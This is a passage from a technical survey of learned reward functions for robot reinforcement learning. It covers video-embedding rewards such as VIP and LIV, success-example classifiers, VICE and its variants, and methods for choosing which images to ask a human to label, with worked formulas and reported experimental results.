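Each frame should be about one step further from the goal than the frame after it. When $k$ frames remain, the distance is $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}$, a discounted count of those frames. The videos don't need labels, and there are no robots in them.

To use VIP, a person supplies a goal image, and the robot's reward for each step is the decrease in distance to that image in the embedding, $d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$. Ma and colleagues justify this form with the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, but the theorem doesn't correct errors in the distance. If the embedding places a failure close to the goal, the policy that earns the most reward still leads to the failure.

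VIP was a clear improvement on earlier networks. Its distances fell more smoothly over the course of a video, so correct movements lowered the reward less often. Ma and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles, with a planner that tries many sequences of movements and picks the one with the highest reward. The planner solved about 30 percent of the tasks with VIP, and 44 percent when it could try more sequences. With rival networks, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found movements that scored well without advancing the task. The camera angle still mattered. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward closely matched a hand-written one from at least one angle, but not necessarily from all three.

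On a real arm, the team used VIP to decide which steps from about 20 demonstrations a policy should imitate most closely. The arm then folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 when it imitated all steps equally. Errors in the reward matter less in this use, because the reward only has to rank steps that a person has already performed.

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to VIP, accepts text such as "apple in black pot" in place of the goal image. It was trained on 90,000 captioned clips from kitchens, combining VIP's objective with a second one that pulls the last frame of each clip towards its caption. In planning tests on two sets of simulated tasks, LIV's reward led to success in 1.3 and 29.7 percent of cases. After further training on data from the same simulated scenes, it led to success in 20.0 and 55.2 percent, so a reward that was supposed to work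 anywhere still depended heavily on data from the scenes where it was used.

### What later tests found

Later researchers tested these rewards on failed attempts, which a robot produces in large numbers while it learns. In *ReWiND*, Zhang and colleagues checked whether LIV ranked failures lowest, near-successes next and successes highest. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. LIV scored −0.32, so it tended to rank attempts in reverse order. After further training on 20 other tasks from the same simulator, it scored 0.47.

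Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, tested VIP on a real arm. The arm started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations and then practised each task for 100 attempts, which took between an hour and an hour and a half. For comparison, it also practised with their own reward, which compares how points on the relevant object move with how they move in videos of people doing the task. The success rates, in percent, were:

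| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| Fold a cloth | 45 | 8.3 | 73.3 |
| Wipe a counter | 40 | 21.7 | 56.7 |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run of the folding task, the arm skipped the grasp and moved its hand straight to the opposite corner, where the hand appears in the goal image. The cloth-draping baseline's failure recurred here even though VIP's reward was computed from the whole image. In the microwave task, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway, but still received some reward.

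Verghese and Atkeson attribute the problem partly to training videos that mostly show successes. When a hand pulls back from a microwave in these videos, it nearly always pulls the door open, so the network doesn't learn from them that the door is what matters. The two researchers also criticize using time to measure progress, because if a person pauses halfway through a task, all the frames before the pause appear further from the goal than they are.

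The gap between human and robot videos can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues trained VIP on expert videos of the simulated robot tasks themselves, and it was still misled when a gripper made the motions of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle, though they show this for one selected attempt. VIP also did better when the robot had more time to learn. Verghese and Atkeson found that it performed about as well as their own reward in a simulated cabinet task with 300,000 steps of practice.

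Their motion reward needs a separate model for each task, whereas VIP is a single network for all tasks. The motion reward also relies on existing programs that detect the object, trace its outline and follow points on it. Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of perception system, but by 2026 engineers could use ready-made programs instead of building a system for each task.

Another response is to train on failures as well. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate progress, using both successful demonstrations and real attempts in which the robot stalled, lost progress or recovered.

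## Can pictures of success replace a written reward?

A person who can't write a formula for a task can still show the robot what they want, and an algorithm can work out a reward from that. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well, and searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

### From demonstrations to pictures

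Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy equally good, so no behaviour contradicts it. A common way to choose among them is to assume that the expert usually acts well, but not perfectly. If the scene responds predictably to each movement, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is then proportional to an exponential of its total reward:

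$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

A rollout that earns one more point is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm adjusts $r$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. A reward of zero now fits the demonstrations poorly, because it makes pushing the mug off the table as likely as pushing it onto the coaster.

The recordings take the most effort to produce. Singh and colleagues point out that people often have to move the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, which takes time and doesn't come naturally. They also object that showing the robot how to do a task defeats a central purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot work that out for itself.

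Providing a picture of the finished task requires much less work, since the person just puts the mug on the coaster by hand and photographs it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, note that people can supply such pictures even for tasks they don't know how to solve. A person can use two arms where the robot has one, or search the internet for images. The robot then has to discover the movements by trial and error.

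### A classifier as the reward

The simplest way to use success examples is to train a binary classifier on them, together with images of failure, before the robot starts. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot learns, and the reward for each image is the logarithm of its estimated probability of success:

$$r(s) = \log p(y=1|s)$$

The logarithm can make this reward useful long before the first success. Suppose the estimated probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 as the mug approaches the coaster. The probability grows by 0.009 and then by 0.09, but its logarithm grows by 2.3 both times. According to Singh and colleagues, log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal.

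The training data doesn't guarantee that the network's output will rise gradually as the mug approaches the coaster. A mug 2 centimetres from the coaster and a mug 20 centimetres away both have the label 0. If a network fits these labels very well, its output may jump from almost 0 to almost 1 at the edge of the coaster, which makes the reward hardly better than a sparse one. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) describes the same problem and adds that telling success from failure is easier than learning to succeed, so the classifier tends to learn faster than the policy early in training.

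Singh and colleagues smooth the classifier with a method called mixup, which trains it on blends of two images. A blend that is 70 percent success image and 30 percent failure image gets the label 0.7. This encourages the classifier's output to change gradually between the two images.

### Why a fixed classifier fails

Training controls the classifier's output only on images that resemble the training data. On other images the output can be anything, including a high probability of success. Singh's 2019 article describes a robot at Berkeley that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier as its reward. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the robot hadn't finished the push. The robot had moved its arm in an unusual way that didn't appear among the negative examples.

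Such errors matter much more here than in ordinary image classification. A classifier that wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 failures the robot could produce would look excellent on a random sample of images. But reinforcement learning searches for the images with the highest output, and the false positives are among them. If a strange arm position is easier to reach than the marker, the robot is likely to find it first. Leaving would then gain it little, because $\log 1 = 0$ is the highest reward the classifier can give.

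More negative examples help only if they include the failures the robot will discover. Singh writes that the examples would have to cover every situation the robot could reach, and nobody can photograph all of those in advance.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, saw similar behaviour in simulated robots trained with fixed reward models. One arm learned to lift an object, drop it and keep collecting reward with its gripper outside the camera's view. Another, meant to stack cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil added a second network that checks whether an image resembles the reward model's training data and sets the reward to zero if it doesn't. With this check, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The check prevents the robot from collecting reward in unfamiliar situations, but the reward model is still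 not trained on what the robot does.

### Success as a random event

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps training the classifier while the robot learns. It describes the task differently, in terms of a desired event, such as the mug being on the coaster. Let $e_t = 1$ if the event happens at step $t$. The robot never observes $e_t$ directly and has only its probability, $p_t = p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)$. The robot aims to make the event likely, in a sense the person chooses.

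The ALL query asks for the event at every step. If the steps count as independent once the states and actions are known, the probability for a whole rollout is the product of the $p_t$. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

This is an ordinary total reward with $r = \log p_t$, the same reward that the fixed classifier gives. The ANY query asks for the event at least once:

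$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)$$

This is no longer a sum of rewards, so the learning algorithm needs a different rule. If $q_t$ is the probability that the event happens at step $t$ or later, then $q_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,q_{t+1}$, because the event either happens at step $t$ or doesn't and may still happen later.

The two queries can prefer different behaviour, as two invented rollouts of three steps show:

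| Rollout | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fairly close to the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Starts far away, ends at the goal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.919 |

ALL suits tasks such as keeping a unicycle balanced, while ANY suits tasks that need doing only once. Fu and colleagues compared the two queries, using hand-written event probabilities, on two simulated tasks: moving a running robot to a target position and throwing a block at a target. The average distance to the target was about the same for both queries, but the smallest distance was lower with ANY, at 0.97 against 2.01 for the runner and 0.25 against 0.36 for the block.

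ANY has weaknesses too. It doesn't account for whether the mug stays on the coaster afterwards. It also treats each step as an independent chance of success, even when the image hasn't changed. If the arm holds still for 20 steps in a position with a success probability of 0.2, the formula gives 0.99, although the repeated images provide no new evidence.

### Learning the event probability from examples

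For tasks with camera images, the event probability has to be learned from data. Under the ALL query, Fu and colleagues assume that the event happens throughout the expert's behaviour, so learning its probability requires full demonstrations, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Under the ANY query, examples of the moment of success are enough.

VICE starts with a set of success examples and an untrained policy, and then repeats these steps:

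1. The robot runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. Training updates a classifier, here called the discriminator, to tell the success examples from the policy's own data.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward computed from the discriminator.

If the arm reaches a strange position that the discriminator wrongly classifies as success, recordings of that position become negative examples in the next round. The discriminator's output for them then falls, so the policy has to change to get a high reward. Nobody has to anticipate the failure or supply negative examples. This method resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

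The discriminator has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a|s)}$$

When data come from two sources in equal amounts, the best possible classifier outputs, at each point, the share of the data that comes from the first source. The policy's probability $\pi(a|s)$ for its own action is known and can go directly into the formula, so only $f$, the output of a neural network, has to be learned. In theory, $f$ approaches $\log p(e=1|s,a)$ as training converges.

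The reward for the policy is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $1-D$ has the same denominator as $D$, with $\pi(a|s)$ on top, the denominators cancel:

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\pi(a|s)} = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$$

Suppose $\exp(f) = 0.4$ and the policy gave its action probability 0.1. Then $D = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, and the reward is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The right-hand side gives the same number, $\log 0.4 - \log 0.1 = \log 4$. If the policy later chooses this action with probability 0.4 and $f$ hasn't changed, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to 0.

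The average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's entropy, so this is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward and a temperature of 1. An algorithm such as soft actor-critic already adds the entropy, so it needs only $f$.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the derivation contains an approximation. The formula accounts for how often the policy chooses each action but not for how often it visits each state, so the negative examples are not the unbiased sample the theory requires.

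The formula also needs an action for every success example to compute $\pi(a|s)$, but a photograph doesn't include one. Singh and colleagues therefore sample an action from the current policy for each picture. They also take the negative examples from the replay buffer, so that VICE can reuse old data.

### What happened in the 2018 tests

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to move through a small maze, seen from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a place 3 metres away, using its joint angles and coordinates instead of images. Pusher was the pushing task with the two-term hand-written reward, and the policy used images together with the arm's joint angles and velocities. They used 1,000 success examples for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher.

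The comparison included a fixed classifier, trained on the same success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. It also included a true success signal, a sparse reward for being in the goal region. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
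| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the fixed classifier in every row. With the classifier and the ANY query, the ant ended up further from the goal, on average, than where it started. The choice between ALL and ANY made little difference to VICE here, unlike in the tests with hand-written probabilities.

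The method was far too slow for a physical robot. Ant and Pusher each took 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, and those 10 million steps would take about 100 days at the pace of the real mug task. The method also needs thousands of success pictures, which is a lot to collect. Singh and colleagues later put the usual number at around 50,000 for image tasks, more than Fu and colleagues report for any of theirs.

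A more efficient learning algorithm made VICE practical. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training physical robots, includes it alongside fixed classifiers and hand-written rewards.

### How could examples beat the true signal?

On Ant and Pusher, VICE outperformed even the true success signal. That signal is always correct, but it stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal region by chance. The discriminator can give higher scores to states that look more like the success examples, and it lowers the scores of states the policy already visits often. Both effects can draw the robot towards the goal before it has ever reached it. In Maze, where random movements were apparently enough to find the goal, the true signal worked best.

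VICE had hundreds or thousands of examples of what the goal looks like, while the learner with the true signal had to find the goal first. The result suggests that success examples can supply some of the guidance a programmer would otherwise add through reward shaping. It doesn't show that a learned reward is better information than a correct one.

That guidance can also be missing or wrong. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-dimensional maze where the robot starts in one corner and the success examples are in the opposite corner. A classifier trained to fit the data perfectly can draw a sharp boundary anywhere between them, and the reward then barely changes wherever the robot goes. Common ways of smoothing the classifier instead created misleading peaks in the reward, where a robot could get stuck.

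Their remedy is to measure how firmly the data rule out success. For each state, the method asks how well a classifier could fit if that state had the label "success", and how well if it had the label "failure". Let $p_1$ be the probability of success after training with the first label, and $p_0$ the probability of failure after training with the second. The reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}$$

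Suppose the classifier keeps a separate tally for each state, and the robot has visited one state $N$ times without success. Adding one success to that tally gives $p_1 = 1/(N+1)$, while adding one failure instead gives $p_0 = 1$. The reward is then $p_1/(p_0 + p_1) = 1/(N+2)$, which is 0.5 for a new state, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98, so the robot has a reason to try new states. A neural network also generalizes between similar states, so unexplored states that resemble the success examples can get a higher reward than other unexplored ones.

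Training two classifiers for every state would take too long, so Li and colleagues train one network that adapts quickly to each new label. They report that the method solved navigation and manipulation tasks that were difficult or impossible for earlier methods.

### The robot's own successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as negative, including successes. Once the robot has learned to put the mug on the coaster, VICE adds those successes to the training data as examples of failure.

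In theory, success still earns a higher reward than failure as the policy succeeds more often, but the margin shrinks. Suppose half of the training images are success examples, the other half come from the policy, and the discriminator's output depends only on whether an image shows success. If a fifth of the policy's images show success, the ideal output for a success is $1/(1+0.2) = 0.83$. If all of them do, the output is 0.5. A failure gets 0 in both cases, because the success examples contain no failures.

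A real discriminator takes thousands of pixels as input. When the policy's successes look like the person's examples, the discriminator can reduce its error further only by finding differences unrelated to the task, such as different light on the day the person took the photographs. If there are few success examples, it can also memorize them. In either case, the robot's own successes can get a reward as low as its failures.

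Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the effect of labelling successful attempts as negatives. They used a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Their method learned from full demonstrations but, like VICE, labelled all of the agent's own attempts negative. When they used the true success signal to remove successful attempts from the negatives, the agent needed at least ten times fewer samples. This isn't a practical fix, because a robot with the true signal wouldn't need to learn a reward.

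Xu and Denil found that the discriminator memorized its training demonstrations in a simulated lifting task. It continued to recognize those demonstrations, but as the policy improved, it recognized fewer and fewer of the ones it wasn't trained on.

### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil argue that the policy's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures, so they should count as unlabelled. Their method doesn't need to find out which attempts succeeded. It only needs $\eta$, the share of successes in the mixture. Let $L_U$ be the average loss from calling every attempt a failure, and $L_P$ the average loss from calling the known successes failures. The part of the loss that belongs to real failures is then

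$$(1-\eta)\,L_N = L_U - \eta\,L_P$$

where $L_N$ is the average loss on real failures. If $L_U = 1.0$, $L_P = 1.8$ and $\eta = 0.5$, only 0.1 is left. Most of the apparent error came from successes that the discriminator had recognized correctly, and training no longer punishes it for them. Because estimates from limited data can push the difference below zero, the method also sets a lower limit.

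On the lifting task, this version came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than the standard one. It also did much better at stacking cubes, though it didn't master the task. The policies received the objects' positions, and only the reward came from images, so the tests don't cover learning entirely from images.

$\eta$ is hard to choose. The discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low and as a success when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. $\eta$ should rise as the robot improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses a similar correction for a fixed collection of old rollouts. It then keeps only the lowest-scoring rollouts as "safe" negatives and trains a new classifier on them.

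### Predicting success without a reward model

Eysenbach and colleagues drop the separate reward model. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict whether an action will lead to success later on. It compares actions that lead to success with all actions, and the second group deliberately includes the first. With suitable weights on the two groups, Bayes' rule gives

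$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p(\text{success later}\,|\,s,a)$$

An action that leads to success a quarter of the time should get $C = 0.2$, since $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. An action that always leads to success should get 0.5. The formula therefore corrects for the successes among the negatives.

At the start, nobody knows which actions lead to success, so the method works backwards from the examples. Each success example has the label 1, and each recorded step has a label computed from the classifier's prediction $C$ for the next step. If $w = C/(1-C)$, the label is $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$. With $w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the label is 0.33, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.495. Over many updates, the estimates spread from the goal back to the early movements.

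Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, using object positions instead of images. The method learned to hammer in a nail and to move an object between bins, while VICE and the other methods they tested made no progress on either. For opening a drawer, a single example worked about as well as 200. From images, the method learned to reach for objects of new sizes and to clear an object off a table, but it and all the other methods failed on the more difficult tasks.

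The same paper points out that VICE in effect assumes the person visits each situation as often as the robot does, an assumption earlier work had left unstated. If 80 of 100 photographs show a book in the left slot of a shelf, the left slot may be the better place, or the person may have used it more often, and the photographs alone can't show which. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who tidies things away at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. The robot would rate high shelves as more satisfactory, even if they are much harder for it to reach.

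Their own method makes the same assumption, although they found that it often works when the assumption is false. They also analyse a cautious alternative that prepares for the least favourable explanation of the photographs. A robot following it tries to reach many of the success examples, not just the easiest, so it still succeeds if some are mislabelled.

### Adding the robot's successes to the examples

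If the robot's successful attempts are labeled, they can be used as positive examples instead of negative ones. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a discriminator to tell successful attempts from failed ones and add each new attempt to the correct group. At every step, the robot receives a reward of $\log D - \log(1-D)$, clipped to a fixed range, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. This is added to a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

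Tsao and colleagues also tested the objection to VICE directly. In a simulated task with a can, they mixed successful attempts into the negative examples, and the robot learned more slowly as the proportion of successes rose. The size of the effect depends on how good the policy already is. When they improved policies that already succeeded some of the time, updating the positive examples worked clearly better than keeping them fixed. When the robot started from nothing with 200 demonstrations, both versions did equally well. They suggest that the training data were nearly the same in that case, because a policy that always fails has no successes to mislabel.

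On a real robot arm, the method improved a policy that had first learned from more than 60,000 recorded rollouts. The improved policy succeeded more than 80 percent of the time at putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. When the only reward was for finishing the task, the policy failed to improve on the first two tasks.

In a related approach, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the reward at each step to the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It learns this probability from a success or failure label at the end of each attempt.

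Both methods need a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, and a person provided it in Tsao and colleagues' tests on a real arm. VICE needs no such judgments after the initial pictures, but it has to treat every success the robot achieves as a failure. Singh and colleagues compromised by having the robot ask a person about only a small selection of the images it has seen.

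## Which states should the robot ask a person about?

In Singh and colleagues' real mug task, the robot took 6,200 steps and asked a person 25 questions, so the person labeled about one image in 250. With so few labels, the choice of which images to show the person matters a lot.

### Scores for a few grasps

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, let a robot choose which of its attempts at a task a person should score with a number. They note that people can often rate attempts at a task they would struggle to demonstrate, such as making a robot throw a basketball. Asking a person which of two attempts is better yields only one bit of information. According to a review of psychology experiments that they cite, people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in a single respect. But scores are noisy, and a person may give the same grasp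 600 points today and 650 tomorrow.

The method describes each rollout by a few measurements, called its outcome $o$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an uncertainty along with each prediction, then estimates the score of every outcome. It assumes that similar outcomes have similar scores:

$$k(o,o') = \theta_0^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ measures how strongly two scores vary together under the model. Training determines $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The scores of two outcomes have a correlation of 0.61 if the outcomes are $\theta_1$ apart, and 0.01 if they are $3\theta_1$ apart. One rating therefore gives information about similar grasps but almost none about very different ones.

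For each outcome, the model gives an expected score $\mu(o)$, which serves as the robot's reward, and a standard deviation $\sigma(o)$. After every round of practice, the program looks for the outcome with the best chance of beating the highest-scoring one so far, $R_{\text{best}}$, by a margin $\xi$:

$$PI(o) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(o) - R_{\text{best}} - \xi}{\sigma(o)}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the best score is 500 and the margin is 50, so a grasp must score above 550. A grasp with an expected score of 450 and a standard deviation of 100 has a 16 percent chance of doing so. A less familiar grasp, with an expected score of 300 and a standard deviation of 200, has an 11 percent chance, so the program nominates the first.

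The robot doesn't ask about the nominated grasp if a person has already rated it, or if the ratio of the model's uncertainty to the noise in people's scores is below a threshold. If that noise has a standard deviation of 40, the ratio for the first grasp is 100/40 = 2.5. This is above a threshold of 2, so the robot would repeat the grasp for the person, receive a score, update the model and look for another candidate. With a threshold of 3, it would go back to practising instead.

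Daniel and colleagues tuned these choices on a simulated arm that had to reach a point. Of the four selection rules they compared, the one above needed the fewest questions, though its final performance was slightly lower. Raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions but moderately reduced performance.

They then used the method on a real five-fingered hand that had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The hand had no camera, and the outcome was the set of forces at its fingertips. Each of three trials lasted 150 grasps, and the researchers did the rating themselves. The hand learned a good grasp in every trial, after 6, 12 and 27 questions. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps, so the hand had to find a new way of holding the box. This produced unfamiliar forces, and the number of questions rose sharply.

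With a hand-written reward for total fingertip force, the robot hand learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright. With the reward model from the first trial, the hand also learned to grasp a wooden pestle without any new ratings.

Fingertip forces are just a few numbers, and someone had to know they were the right ones to measure. If the formula for $k$ were applied directly to camera images, its distance would be pixel distance, which would have the same weaknesses here as it does as a reward. Singh and colleagues wanted to learn from images, so they used a neural network as the reward model. They also replaced the score with a yes-or-no answer, which they consider easier to give.

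### Asking about the likeliest success

Their basic method is called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). It works as follows:

1. A person supplies some labelled images, and training fits a success classifier to them.
2. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps with $\log p(y=1|s)$ as its reward.
3. The program goes through the images recorded since the last question and picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success.
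4. The robot shows this image to the person, who says whether it counts as success.
5. The image and its label join the training data, the classifier trains further, and the robot goes back to practising.

The selection rule in step 3 is

$$k = \arg\max_t\; \log p(y=1|s_t)$$

where $t$ runs over the steps since the last question. The image with the highest probability is also the one with the highest reward. Because the program computes rewards afresh whenever it draws a step from the replay buffer, a single answer can change the reward for everything the robot has done so far.

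Singh and colleagues chose the interval between questions based on how long they expected training to take and how many questions they were willing to answer, which was between 25 and 75 on the real robot.

The more common choice in machine learning is uncertainty sampling, which selects the example whose label the classifier predicts with the least confidence. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale. For ordinary classification, *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) found that uncertainty sampling beat the alternatives on most of the datasets tested, all of them tables, and recommends it as the first choice for a new task.

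Suppose the robot has recorded five images since its last question. The table shows the reward for each and the classifier's cross-entropy loss if the person answers "no". The last column is the loss the classifier itself would expect, averaged over both answers, which equals its entropy:

| Estimated probability of success | Reward | Loss after a "no" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
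| 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | −0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.88 | −0.13 | 2.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | −0.03 | 3.51 | 0.13 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the image at 0.51, which has the highest expected loss. RAQ picks the image at 0.97, which seems wasteful because the classifier already gives "yes" a probability close to 1.

### Why aim at false positives?

The last column of the table is correct only if the classifier's probabilities are, so that, for example, 97 of every 100 images rated 0.97 show success. But the policy exploits the classifier's mistakes, so the images it produces are not a representative sample. If half of the images rated 0.97 were failures, the average loss on them would be 1.77, compared with 0.69 for the uncertain image. The average loss on images rated 0.97 exceeds 0.69 once more than about 19 percent of them are failures.

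Singh and colleagues give two reasons for asking about images with high ratings rather than images that confuse the classifier. Only an image with a high rating can be a false positive, the kind of error the policy exploits. Failures are also much easier to get than successes in most tasks, so many images that confuse the classifier are uninteresting failures, and asking about them uses up the person's patience. They report that uncertainty sampling did not produce very good results, but they give no figures.

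The rule does not look for the opposite mistake, a low rating for a state that completes the task. Suppose all the success photographs show a book in the left slot of a shelf, and the robot puts it in the right one. The classifier rates the result at 0.20, although the task is complete. A "yes" would be very informative, but the person never sees the image if anything else in the same interval has a higher rating. The low reward also steers the policy away from the right slot, so the robot has fewer and fewer chances to ask about it. The error can still disappear, without help from the rule, if the classifier learns from other answers what the two placements have in common.

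Asking about the highest-rated image in each interval also ignores how much the robot has already learned. Once the mug regularly lands on the coaster, these images may look nearly the same, and the person keeps answering "yes". Early in training, the best of 250 images may have a probability of only 0.04, and the robot still asks about it. Daniel and colleagues' robot, by contrast, could go a round without asking a question.

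### Combining questions with VICE

RAQ gets human labels for only tens of the robot's tens of thousands of steps, so its classifier learns from roughly 0.1 percent of the data. VICE uses all of the data as negative examples, but its set of success examples never grows. Singh and colleagues combined the two methods in VICE-RAQ.

Because the negative examples come from the replay buffer, many are from old versions of the policy. Strictly speaking, these images should carry importance weights. If the current policy is half as likely to take a step as the old one was, that step would then count half as much. Singh and colleagues leave these weights out, citing earlier work that found similar methods don't need them.

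The buffer also usefully dilutes the robot's own successes among the negatives. Suppose it holds 6,000 images and half of the latest 1,000 show success. Successes then make up 8 percent of the negatives, compared with 50 percent if only the latest images counted. For a discriminator that judges by success alone, the ideal output for a successful image is $1/(1+0.08) = 0.92$ with the buffer and 0.67 without it. This advantage shrinks as the buffer fills with successes.

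Singh and colleagues argue that the actions sampled for the success photographs eventually give the same result as real ones, because the policy approaches expert behaviour as training converges. But early in training, the sampled actions come from a robot that can't yet do the task.

After each stretch of practice, the program updates the discriminator's network $f$, then updates the policy using $f(s)$ as the reward. At fixed intervals, the robot asks a person about the image with the highest $f(s)$. If the answer is "yes", the program adds the image to the success examples.

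In VICE-RAQ, only a "yes" changes the reward. An image that gets a "no" is already in the replay buffer, so it already counts as a failure, and Singh and colleagues see no need to add it again. In RAQ, either answer changes the reward.

An image that receives a "yes" is then both a success example and a negative example. If there are 81 success examples and 6,000 images in the buffer, and each training batch draws equally from both, the program uses the image as a success example about 74 times as often as it uses it as a negative one. The person's answer therefore easily outweighs the automatic label. Adding a second copy of an image to the 6,000 negatives after a "no" would hardly matter. A "no" could have more influence if the program kept confirmed failures in a separate set and drew them more often, but the algorithm has no such set.

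The questions expose false positives in RAQ, but in VICE-RAQ the automatic negatives do that, and the questions find new success examples. Asking about the highest-rated image still makes sense because it is the most likely to get a "yes". But if that image already looks like the person's photographs, the "yes" adds little variety, while the robot doesn't ask about the image of the book in the right slot, which would add a lot.

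### Smoothing the reward with mixup

VICE-RAQ also uses mixup, the training on blended images that is meant to keep the classifier's output from jumping at the edge of the coaster. For images $s_i$ and $s_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, it creates a new training example:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws the share $\lambda$ at random from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the tests, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A larger $\alpha$ makes nearly equal blends more common.

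Suppose $s_i$ shows success, $s_j$ shows failure and $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with the value 200 in the first image and 40 in the second becomes 152 in the blend, and the label is 0.7. The cross-entropy loss on this blend is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier outputs exactly 0.7. An output of 0.99 raises the loss to 1.39, so training discourages outputs near 0 or 1 on blended images.

A blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, with one faint mug on the coaster and another beside it, rather than a single mug halfway there. A smooth change between images therefore need not match the mug's progress toward the coaster. In simulation, mixup helped a lot with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance at pushing the mug.

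### Doubt about the case or doubt in the model?

Singh and colleagues expected that a better selection rule could reduce the number of questions, and suggested measuring the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier may give a probability of 0.5 because the state is ambiguous, as when a mug stands half on the coaster and people would disagree about it too. It may also give 0.5 because its training data included nothing like the image, in which case one answer could improve it a lot.

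One way to separate the two is to train several classifiers on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they agree. If classifier $i$ of $m$ gives the probability $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average, their disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i)$$

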